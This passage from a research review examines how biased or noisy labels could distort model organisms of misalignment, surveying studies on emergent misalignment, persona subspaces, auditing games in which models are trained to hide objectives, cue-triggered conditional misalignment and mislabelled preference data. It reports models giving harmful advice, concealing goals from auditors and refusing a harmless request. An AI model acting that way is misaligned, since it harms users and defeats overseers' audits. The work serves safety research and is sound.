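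This view allows that different harmful datasets can produce different bad characters, as they did in the OpenAI experiments. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers and recommended illegal acts more often than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Several of the ten features correspond to sarcasm, and one of these was more active in the models trained on obviously wrong advice.

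### Removing and adding a character

Nadaf tested whether such a structure causes the misbehaviour, using one model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf first located the structure before any harmful fine-tuning, by having the model process the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

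Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced an organism with a misalignment rate of 27.7%. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%, with larger doses producing higher rates. A random addition of equal strength produced no misalignment.

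The experiment was designed to distinguish between two explanations. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about their author and adjusts a general picture of the author that affects all its answers. On the accumulation account, the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of changes that help with the narrow task. Nadaf favours the inference account because the subspace existed before fine-tuning and was enough by itself to cause misalignment.

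Several results are less favourable. Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to install, so the model may have lost its ability to play any reckless character, or perhaps any character at all. Removing it from a finished organism eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The control with requested code also did not give the expected result in this model. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code presented as educational. Nadaf found the expected difference only in a more sensitive measure of the first training step, and it was small.

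### What the model itself believes

A text can also imply a bad character when nothing in it is harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They had the model write these answers and then make them worse in three rounds of rewriting. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In trivia, for example, a mild error placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one described it as floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

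In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the lower the probability the original model assigned to the answers it was trained on, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. This alone can't show that the low probability caused the misalignment, because the least probable answers were also the most absurd.

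The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that held the false claim constant. They chose 12 recent facts that the model knew and wrote two sets of training data for a false version of each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had it describe a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences. They left the instructions out of the training data. Training on the coherent descriptions produced less misalignment than training on the bare assertions for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the bare assertions, misalignment was higher when their internal activity still favoured the truth more strongly (a correlation of 0.96, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern).

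This fits the view that the model learns a character, because someone who asserts what they know to be false is a liar, and dishonesty was among the internal traits that rose most in the first experiment. But when the researchers projected the two kinds of false data onto eight such traits, they found no difference that could explain why one did more damage. Belief doesn't fully explain it either, because models trained on the coherent story were less misaligned even when compared with models that retained the same degree of belief in the truth.

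Ordinary harm screening missed the false-fact datasets. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset and an LLM judge at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of the bad medical and financial advice. The model's own belief that an answer was wrong predicted the outcome better than a harm label did. What an organism learns from toxic comments might also depend on whether the model itself classifies a comment as abuse, whatever the annotator thought. This is uncertain, because an insult is not true or false in the way a sum is.

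### Whether the stock of characters degrades

A rival account is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral views while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every item ten times per character on a scale from 0 to 5.

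After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of cases before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also varied more when it was asked the same question again while playing the same character. In one model, Costa and Vicente found that the internal representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions in the last layer, which may mean the characters had become harder to tell apart.

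They also compared the insecure-code models with original models that they told to play a toxic character. The toxic characters rated care and fairness low, but most of the insecure-code models still rated both highly, which would not happen if they had switched to one of these characters.

The damage seems too small to replace the second view as an explanation. Training on secure code also made answers less stable, by 60% on average compared with 75% for insecure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The internal difference was small outside the final layers. Costa and Vicente themselves say that a model can both shift towards a darker character and lose some of its ability to keep characters apart. To the extent that a model organism loses this ability, its erratic answers are a poor guide to what its training texts had in common, whether or not annotators labelled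 those texts correctly.

### How much single examples matter

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the effect of individual examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which gave it a misalignment rate of about 45%. They estimated each example's contribution to misalignment from how it changed the model's parameters. They then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each way.

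Removing a random fifth made hardly any difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The first result supports the second view for scattered errors, though deleting a harmful text disturbs the data less than replacing it with a harmless one. The other two results show that selecting texts by some feature can change the strength of the effect by about 15 percentage points. Annotators who tend to miss a particular sort of harm would be making such a selection.

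When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly. Harmfulness was therefore not the most important feature. The most influential examples also differed between models, so no annotator could identify them from the text alone.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict misalignment from a whole dataset before training. It covers more than 5,000 cases, each combining a model, a dataset and a type of failure such as flattery or deception. A language model samples the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A second reading scores how coherent and deliberate the corruption is, meaning whether it amounts to "a trait the model would adopt rather than scattered noise". A simple statistical model then combines the highest score across all types of failure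 with three other quantities, including how common each failure is.

Given a random case in which the failure appeared and another in which it did not, this method assigns the higher probability to the first 80% of the time. The best language model that only read some examples and guessed did so 65% of the time. The statistical model relied almost entirely on the highest coherence score, as one would expect if models learn consistent traits and ignore noise. However, Chen and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of any labels, and they measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to filter training data, the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

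### A dataset full of harmless texts marked toxic

The two views make different predictions about systematic errors. In a "toxic" training set, half the comments might be real abuse and the other half friendly teasing, song lyrics and casual remarks in AAE. During fine-tuning the model gets only the texts, without the annotators' reasons for marking them. If the harmless texts only diluted the harmful ones, the organism would be a weaker version of one trained on abuse alone. The second view predicts that it would instead learn the character of someone who would write the whole collection, perhaps a blunt, foul-mouthed person who mocks both friends and strangers but has no wish to poison anyone.

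How the researchers present the texts should also matter. If every training request asks for a toxic comment, the organism is only following instructions when it writes one, as in the experiments where users asked for insecure code. It might then learn what its annotators called toxic and produce it on request, while staying polite otherwise. If the same comments appear as answers to ordinary questions, they imply a hostile speaker. Both predictions extend the results on code and advice to data that those experiments did not include.

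A misalignment rate alone could not test them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. The usual rate tracked the overall amount of change well. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the usual eight questions, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

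An organism trained on mislabelled comments could therefore have the same misalignment rate as one trained on real abuse and still misbehave differently. To find out, researchers would have to train one organism on the original labels and another on the same number of examples with corrected labels, then compare the two on each kind of misbehaviour.

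## The third view: checked behaviour matters more than where the data came from

Researchers often use model organisms to test auditing methods. They plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and see whether the method uncovers it. According to the third view, such a study needs only a model that reliably shows the intended behaviour and is otherwise normal. Suppose a tenth of the labels used to train a model to flatter users were wrong. If the trained model flatters users in 90% of test conversations, compared with 5% for the original model, the intended behaviour is still there for the auditor to find.

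Some training data for model organisms is deliberately false. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models in AuditBench on documents about fictional evaluations in which a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour they wanted the models to learn. The models still learned it. The documents didn't need to be accurate because the researchers only needed the models to show the behaviour, which they could measure directly.

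### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran an auditing game with four human teams. The researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, for example by adding needless decimal places or film recommendations to its answers, and to conceal this. Three teams discovered the hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this organism from an open model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, then used preference training to make it exploit all but five, which they held out as a test. The finished model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not only a list of habits. A version given supervised fine-tuning in the second stage did worse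 on this test. Someone worried about biased labels could run a similar check with kinds of abuse absent from the training comments.

Two techniques that make a model write as someone other than the assistant had revealed the secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original organism. They almost never worked on the replication, even though both organisms had the same intended behaviour and similar training.

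AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat the game many times. To check that training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of the 56 organisms in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. The agent then questioned each organism using various tools and made ten guesses about what the organism was hiding. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

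The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the organism. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for organisms that learned the behaviour from documents and were then trained to conceal it using rewritten answers, but only 22.2% for those that learned it from sample conversations and were then trained to conceal it using their own confessions as bad examples. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise how often the organisms misbehaved, which may explain part of the gap.

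### Equal behaviour, unequal results

Szablewski and colleagues did equalise them. They built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Some organisms treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.

The researchers used seven training methods. In one, they inserted examples of the quirk into the original model's preference training to imitate how a quirk might arise during normal development. In the other six, they trained a finished model further on preference pairs, sample conversations or synthetic documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data.

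To match the organisms, the researchers used an LLM judge to measure how often each one showed its quirk on prompts that should trigger it. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, then remeasured the rates on 435 new prompts. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the organism made by the first method. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in at most 1% of answers from the organisms in the main comparison. The researchers also showed samples of each organism's ordinary answers to a language model that hadn't been told the quirk. It guessed the quirk too easily for the submarine organisms trained on documents, so the researchers left those out.

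They then tried to find the quirks from the models' internal activity. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words this activity makes most likely. They applied it to the difference in activity between each organism and the model it came from, during conversations from a general chat dataset. The score in the table is the total probability of submarine-related words among the 100 highest-ranked words in the model's last layer.

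| Training of the submarine organism | Rate of the quirk | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs within the original training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Sample conversations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Sample conversations, alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The rates of the quirk differ by less than 6 points, yet the highest score is 20 times the lowest. Chance in training probably doesn't explain such gaps, since training the cake organisms on the same data in three different orders changed their scores little. But no training method was always the easiest to read, because the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between the two base models.

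The comparison closest to the question of labels changed only the source of the data. Szablewski and colleagues built one set of submarine organisms by rewriting answers from existing datasets and another from wholly synthetic data. The rates of the quirk matched, but it was harder to find with the tools in the organisms trained on synthetic data. The researchers have not identified which features of the data caused this difference.

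After early experiments, they gave up on label flipping, the method most like an annotator's mistake. It works only for quirks that the data already contain, and it reverses judgements that annotators had made for other reasons, such as helpfulness or safety.

Another of their experiments suggests that the style of the training texts affects how easily a quirk can be found. They trained new "student" models on answers written by the organisms. Using one of the tools, an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words), an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the students, even though the students showed the quirk about as often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that made the quirk easier to find, and that the students didn't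 pick up that style. If so, a dialect or a habit of swearing that runs through a set of toxic comments might also affect how easily a tool finds the behaviour, though they didn't test this.

These results are a serious problem for the simple version of the third view, because two organisms can misbehave equally often and still lead researchers to different conclusions about the same tool. A defender could reply that researchers should check more than one rate.

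### Trigger cases and counterfactual cases

Wang and colleagues propose such checks in their work on medical organisms. They planted three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, recommending aggressive treatment because the patient is young, and choosing a low dose because the patient is Asian. They measured two rates for each organism:

r = P(biased answer | the patient has the trait)

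r_c = P(biased answer | the patient does not have the trait).

The second is the counterfactual rate, r_c. Without it, a model that recommends aggressive treatment to everyone would look like a perfect example of age bias. For the age and race biases, Wang and colleagues accepted an organism only if r was at least 60% and r_c was at most 30%. For the gender bias, they required an r of at least 75% and an r_c of at most 5%. 163 of the 603 candidates passed. Each rate came from only 50 test questions, so a measured 60% could easily be wrong by 10 points.

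A counterfactual rate could also expose an organism that reacts to dialect instead of harm. Suppose an organism is meant to answer hateful messages with abuse, but its training labels often marked friendly messages in AAE as hateful. It responds abusively to 90% of hateful messages in AAE, which looks like success. The researchers then remove the hateful content from those messages but keep the dialect. An organism that reacts to hate would answer normally, while one that reacts to dialect would still be abusive, giving a high r_c.

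Both organisms would pass if the researchers used harmless messages in white-aligned English as the counterfactuals. The check that Szablewski and colleagues made with 1,000 general prompts would probably miss the problem too, unless many of those prompts were in AAE. Someone who knows the dialect would also have to confirm that the edited messages are harmless, or the test would repeat the annotators' original mistake.

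Wang and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the organisms. They measured general knowledge, medical accuracy and the quality of ordinary conversation, each relative to the original model. To measure how natural an organism's reasoning was, they showed an LLM judge written solutions to school maths problems and asked whether the organism or the original model had produced them. If the judge is right with probability d, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, so an organism scores 1 if the judge can't tell it from the original. Finally, they checked whether the average change in the model's internal activity on unrelated text revealed the planted behaviour.

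Organisms that show the target behaviour equally often can differ greatly on these checks. Wang and colleagues re-examined the cake organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had made. Two of them expressed the false beliefs equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally.

Wang and colleagues then had an AI auditor look for the bias in each of the 163 medical organisms. It did best on race and worst on age. One reason may be that the organisms' written reasoning openly used the patient's race in 79% of biased answers, but the patient's age in only 9%. The other checks were also related to what the tools found, but the direction varied. Among the race organisms, a tool similar to the logit lens found more about the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender organisms, it found less in those that were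 better at conversation (−0.40). These are only correlations, as they acknowledge, so improving an organism's scores might not make it a better test bed.

### Traces of narrow training

Training on a narrow set of examples can also leave traces that would make an organism unrealistically easy to audit. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 organisms built from seven models. They ran each organism and the model it was built from on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few words. They then translated this difference into words, and added it to the organism's activity while it answered unrelated questions.

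The average difference often revealed the training data. When the researchers amplified it in an organism trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent that had these readings and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad topic or aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 questions but no readings did so for 39%.

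Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to a meaning shared by all the training examples. If every text is about cake, the model can predict the texts better by carrying a weak, constant signal for cake. When the researchers removed the constant signal, the three models they tested became worse at predicting their training texts, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. By the same reasoning, an organism trained on toxic comments that are mostly in AAE might carry a constant trace of the dialect. This is an inference, because none of the 33 organisms was trained on annotated comments.

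The evidence for mixing in unrelated data, the obvious remedy, is uneven. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly reduced the traces, though one model then learned the intended false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed training and unrelated data in equal amounts and compared eight pairs of organisms using activation oracles. With mixing, the quirk was harder to find in two pairs, easier in two, and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues mixed in chat data and found that the organisms' reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons.

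Arcadia Alignment found cruder traces in the smaller AuditBench models trained on documents. Of 18,584 answers, 15.2% mentioned the fictional PRISM-4 or its maker, often in response to questions unrelated to AI. Most of the organisms that Arcadia Alignment tested also had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. In the comments on the post, one of AuditBench's creators replied that its main results came from the larger models. Another commenter argued that such flaws matter when researchers use organisms to test auditing methods, but not when they study emergent misalignment.

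All these studies varied how researchers trained the organisms or where the texts came from, but none varied who labelled the texts. They show that two organisms with equal rates of misbehaviour aren't necessarily interchangeable, but not that biased labels cause any of the differences.

### How biased labels could mislead five kinds of conclusion

How much harm biased labels could do depends on what researchers want to conclude from a model organism. The examples below are hypothetical unless they name a study.

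Annotation bias is least likely to undermine the conclusion that a behaviour can arise, because one clear case is enough to establish it. If a model trained on insecure code suggests hiring a hitman, such training can have broad effects, whatever the flaws in the data. Biased labels can still lead researchers to misdescribe the behaviour. They might report that a model trained on comments labelled toxic has become hostile to its users, when it has only become foul-mouthed. Graders who read its answers would catch the mistake, unless they share the annotators' bias. A failure to produce the behaviour is weaker evidence than a success, because the training set may have contained too little real abuse.

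How often a model organism misbehaves depends on its training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, bad advice produced far more misalignment than insecure code did. Annotators can also affect the rate through what they include in the data. Suppose annotators with racist beliefs leave most anti-Black comments out of the harmful set. An organism trained on that set might make racist remarks in 2% of its answers, compared with 10% for one trained on correctly labelled comments. The researchers would then underestimate how much racism training on harmful comments produces.

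Researchers might compare a model organism with the original model, find a direction in its internal activity that has become stronger, and call it hostility. If many of the training comments were friendly messages in African American English (AAE), the direction might partly represent the dialect. Suppressing it would reduce the abuse, which would seem to confirm the researchers' interpretation, but it could also make the model worse at talking to AAE speakers. To catch this, the researchers could check whether harmless texts in AAE activate the direction more than harmless texts in other varieties of English.

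Flaws in the training data could make researchers misjudge how well an auditing tool detects the planted behaviour. In AuditBench, the auditor succeeds only if one of its ten guesses matches that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an auditor may instead report a problem that the original model already had. Biased labels could add other problems that nobody planted. Suppose researchers want an organism that insults people for their religion, but its training data also teach it to be rude to speakers of African American English. An auditor that finds only the second behaviour has found a real fault but gets no credit, so the researchers underrate the tool. They could also overrate a tool that works only because the organism's training texts share a conspicuous style.

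When researchers use an organism to test whether a remedy works, the greatest danger is that the remedy and the organism share the same mistakes. For example, researchers might train a filter on the labels they used to build the organism, and the filter might block 95% of the organism's "toxic" answers partly because both have learned to associate toxicity with AAE and swearing. In a real product, the same filter could let politely worded threats through while blocking harmless messages from AAE speakers. Arcadia Alignment suggests testing remedies on severe organisms, because a remedy that works in a nearly worst case should also work in milder ones. But training on friendly messages mislabelled as abuse could make an organism milder than its makers believe. A remedy that passed the test might then fail against a model trained only on real abuse.

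## Whether labelling errors average out or are learned

Random labelling mistakes often do little harm to a classifier, because it only has to decide which of two labels is more likely. But a model organism trained to write texts like those labelled harmful also learns to imitate any harmless texts mislabelled as harmful. The effect on its behaviour depends on how many mistakes there are and whether the mislabelled texts have something in common.

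### Why a classifier can survive random errors

Suppose a text has a probability h of being harmful. Annotators miss a harmful text with probability m and wrongly flag a harmless one with probability f. The probability that they label the text harmful is then

h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f.

The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on these labels flags the text whenever this probability is above one half. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), show that this amounts to flagging it when

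h > (½ − f) / (1 − m − f).

If both errors have the same probability, and it is below one half, the threshold is ½, the same as with perfect labels. For example, if annotators err 20% of the time in each direction, they will label a text that is 70% likely to be harmful as harmful 62% of the time, which is still above one half. They will label a text that is 30% likely to be harmful as harmful 38% of the time, which is still below it.

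The errors still move both probabilities closer to one half, so the classifier needs more examples to tell which side a text is on. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call the share of the original distance from one half that remains the relative signal strength. In the example it is 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.6. According to their error bounds, the classifier would need about 2.8 times as many examples (1 / 0.6²) for the same guarantee. They also prove that training as if every label were right is close to the best anyone can do in the worst case. A simple classifier they trained this way achieved the best results so far on CIFAR-N, a set of images with human labelling mistakes.

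These results describe the best possible decision, which ordinary training may not reach. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) compared loss functions, the formulas that score a classifier's mistakes during training. Counting mistakes tolerates label errors well, but is hard to do efficiently. Squared error tolerates only errors that are equally likely for every text, and the other loss functions they analysed do not tolerate even those. Natarajan and colleagues propose giving the two kinds of mistake different weights, which corrects the threshold. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong.

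The protection disappears when errors depend on a feature of the text. Suppose annotators miss 10% of all harmful posts, but wrongly flag 46.3% of harmless posts in AAE and 9.0% of other harmless posts. The last two figures are false positive rates that Sap and colleagues measured for a classifier. The formula then gives a threshold of 8.5% for AAE posts and 50.6% for other posts. A classifier that fitted these labels perfectly would flag an AAE post that was 90% likely to be harmless.

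Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Texts whose labels favour the wrong decision have a relative signal strength of zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that if such texts make up 10% of a collection, any method that learns only from these labels will, in the worst case, have an error rate at least 5 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier, however large the dataset.

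### Why a model that writes text learns the errors

A model that fits its fine-tuning data as closely as possible produces each kind of text as often as it occurs in the training set. If the training set is the pile of texts that annotators labelled harmful, the model learns

(1 − e) · p(text | harmful) + e · p(text | false alarm),

where a false alarm is a harmless text labelled harmful, and e is the share of false alarms in the pile. This share is one minus the precision of the labels, the proportion of texts labelled harmful that really are. The formula assumes that the harmful texts annotators caught are typical of all harmful texts. If they tend to miss one kind of abuse, the first term is skewed as well.

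A classifier turns its probabilities into a yes or a no, which removes small errors. But a language model samples its answers from its probabilities, so if one kind of text makes up a fifth of its training data, it should make up about a fifth of its output. After a short round of fine-tuning, the proportions won't match exactly, because the model also generalises from what it learned before.

When harmful posts are rare, even a low rate of random labelling errors can produce a large share of the posts flagged as harmful. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are harmful and annotators mislabel 2% of all posts at random. They correctly flag 490 harmful posts and wrongly flag 190 harmless ones, so false alarms make up 28% of the flagged posts, even though the errors don't change the best decision for a classifier.

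In a larger example, the errors follow dialect. Of 10,000 posts, 20% are in AAE, and 5% of posts in each dialect are harmful. Annotators catch 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flag harmless ones at the rates above. The table compares the resulting pile with one where the same number of false alarms is spread evenly over all harmless posts.

| | AAE | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
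| Harmful posts caught | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| False alarms that follow dialect | 880 | 684 | 1,564 |
| Resulting pile | 970 | 1,044 | 2,014 |
| False alarms spread evenly | 313 | 1,251 | 1,564 |
| Resulting pile | 403 | 1,611 | 2,014 |

In both piles only 22% of the posts are harmful, so e is 0.78. When the false alarms are spread evenly, AAE makes up 20% of the pile, the same share as in the whole collection. When they follow dialect, it makes up 48%. An organism trained on the first pile would learn to write a mix of abuse and ordinary conversation. One trained on the second would also write a far larger share of its posts in AAE than the people in the original collection did. Most of that AAE would be harmless, since only 9% of the AAE posts in the second pile are harmful, compared with 34% of the others.

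The share of AAE posts, the share of harmful posts and the 90% catch rate are illustrative assumptions. The two false positive rates were measured, but on a classifier rather than on annotators. The result depends heavily on how common harm is. If 30% of posts were harmful and nothing else changed, 70% of the pile would be harmful and 31% would be in AAE. Researchers who search for likely abuse before labelling will therefore have fewer false alarms in the pile, although the search can introduce bias, as with the keyword dataset.

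### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much harmless text a training set can contain before the misbehaviour disappears. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers and varied the proportion that were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were bad. With insecure code, misalignment was only mild even when three quarters were bad.

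Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The questions were about coding, finance, health and law. Three experts had sorted the answers into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The models' performance in their own subject fell steeply once more than half of the data was wrong. Their moral alignment declined noticeably in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and it didn't decline at all in coding.

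These figures come from the paper's graphs because its abstract and discussion contradict each other about smaller amounts of bad data. However, the graphs don't show the effect of fine-tuning by itself, because their point for 100% correct data is the original GPT-4o rather than a model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers.

The two experiments found very different danger points for health advice. This may be partly because Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that gives a malicious answer one time in ten would usually look harmless in such a test.

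The OpenAI result suggests that a set of examples that is 22% harmful would be close to the level at which bad health advice begins to have broad effects, and far below the level for insecure code. But those experiments used deliberately wrong answers rather than wrong labels, and their harmless examples were correct answers, which show the model how a helpful assistant behaves. A false alarm in a toxicity dataset is more likely to be something an annotator could mistake for abuse, such as a rude joke or a song lyric. It may do much less than a correct answer to counteract the real abuse around it.

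Training on some harmless texts may even contribute to misalignment. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on statements of aesthetic preference and on scatological preferences. Neither dataset contained malicious content. They collected 1,200 answers from each model. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned in the aesthetic case and 4.5% in the scatological case, similar to the 4.0% that other researchers had found after training on misaligned code. Many answers were incoherent, including almost a quarter of those from the aesthetic model, so the fine-tuning may also have damaged the models more generally. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that harmless texts flagged by mistake only dilute an organism's behaviour, especially when annotators flagged them for being crude.

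The order of the data also matters. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 examples removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. In a dataset of labelled comments, the false alarms are scattered among the harmful texts, so they wouldn't correct the model as this later training did.

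### Errors that follow a cue

All these tests used general questions, which can miss misbehaviour that the model has learned to show only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with recipes in *Conditional misalignment*. GPT-4.1 wrote fish and seafood recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient or a dangerous step, such as a spoonful of crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, as well as ordinary recipes for dishes without fish. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were harmful, and the presence of fish perfectly predicted which ones.

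They then asked eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and one related to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. The GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner. Neither model's training data covered boredom or money, so the misaligned behaviour extended beyond poisoning fish, but it still depended on the cue.

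The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues report in their main text that there were no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any proportion of poisonous recipes, but their appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%. These answers became more common as the proportion rose.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the models were told to answer inside a Python code template, the misalignment rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data. The amount of bad data that a model can be trained on without showing misalignment therefore depends on the test questions, and the thresholds from the earlier experiments may be too high.

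Further training on good data didn't fully remove the conditional behaviour. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o behaved almost perfectly on the usual questions. With the code template, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

Annotators could create such a cue by accident. Suppose they reliably flag abuse in comments about football but let it pass in comments about politics, where they regard insults as normal. If researchers train an organism on the flagged comments together with ordinary conversation, nearly all the abuse in its training data will be about football. The organism might then be hostile to football fans and polite to everyone else, and the training would appear to have failed if researchers tested it with general questions. Other features that influence annotators, including dialect,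 could become cues in the same way. However, fish predicted poison perfectly in the recipes, while annotators' mistakes follow a feature only some of the time, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't test how strong the link must be.

Models do learn accidental links from ordinary training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool that searches for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong situation. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer, apparently because something in the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The failures usually remained when the researchers reworded the prompts they had found. They could often trace such failures in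 Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, to an unintended pattern in that data.

The closest real example of wrong labels that follow a cue comes from preference training. The interpretability company Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model, before and after DPO. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but still refused otherwise.

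To find the cause, the researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing. They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. The best matches mostly involved harmful requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, for which the dataset labelled compliance as better than refusal. When the researchers removed the 30,000 best matches from the 378,000 pairs and repeated the training, harmful answers fell by 63%. When they kept these pairs but swapped the labels, harmful answers fell by 78%, and mathematics performance dropped slightly.

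Goodfire takes the second result as a sign that the data contains "systematically mislabeled pairs". This overstates the result a little, because swapping the labels also gives the model thousands of new examples of refusing, which would reduce harmful answers even if some of the original labels were defensible. Several of the requests were for crude comedy or for a poem mocking a public figure, and reasonable annotators could prefer an answer that complied. The experiment does show that labels favouring compliance caused much of the behaviour, and that the model learned when to comply instead of averaging these pairs with the many others in which refusing was marked as better.

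Conditional behaviour also complicates a result that favours the second view. Models trained on insecure code seemed well behaved if the users in the training data had requested the code for teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1 model trained this way the test questions in a message that mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. An organism trained to write toxic comments only on request might therefore be less polite in other conversations than it first appears, at least when they resemble the training requests.

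### The unequal influence of single examples

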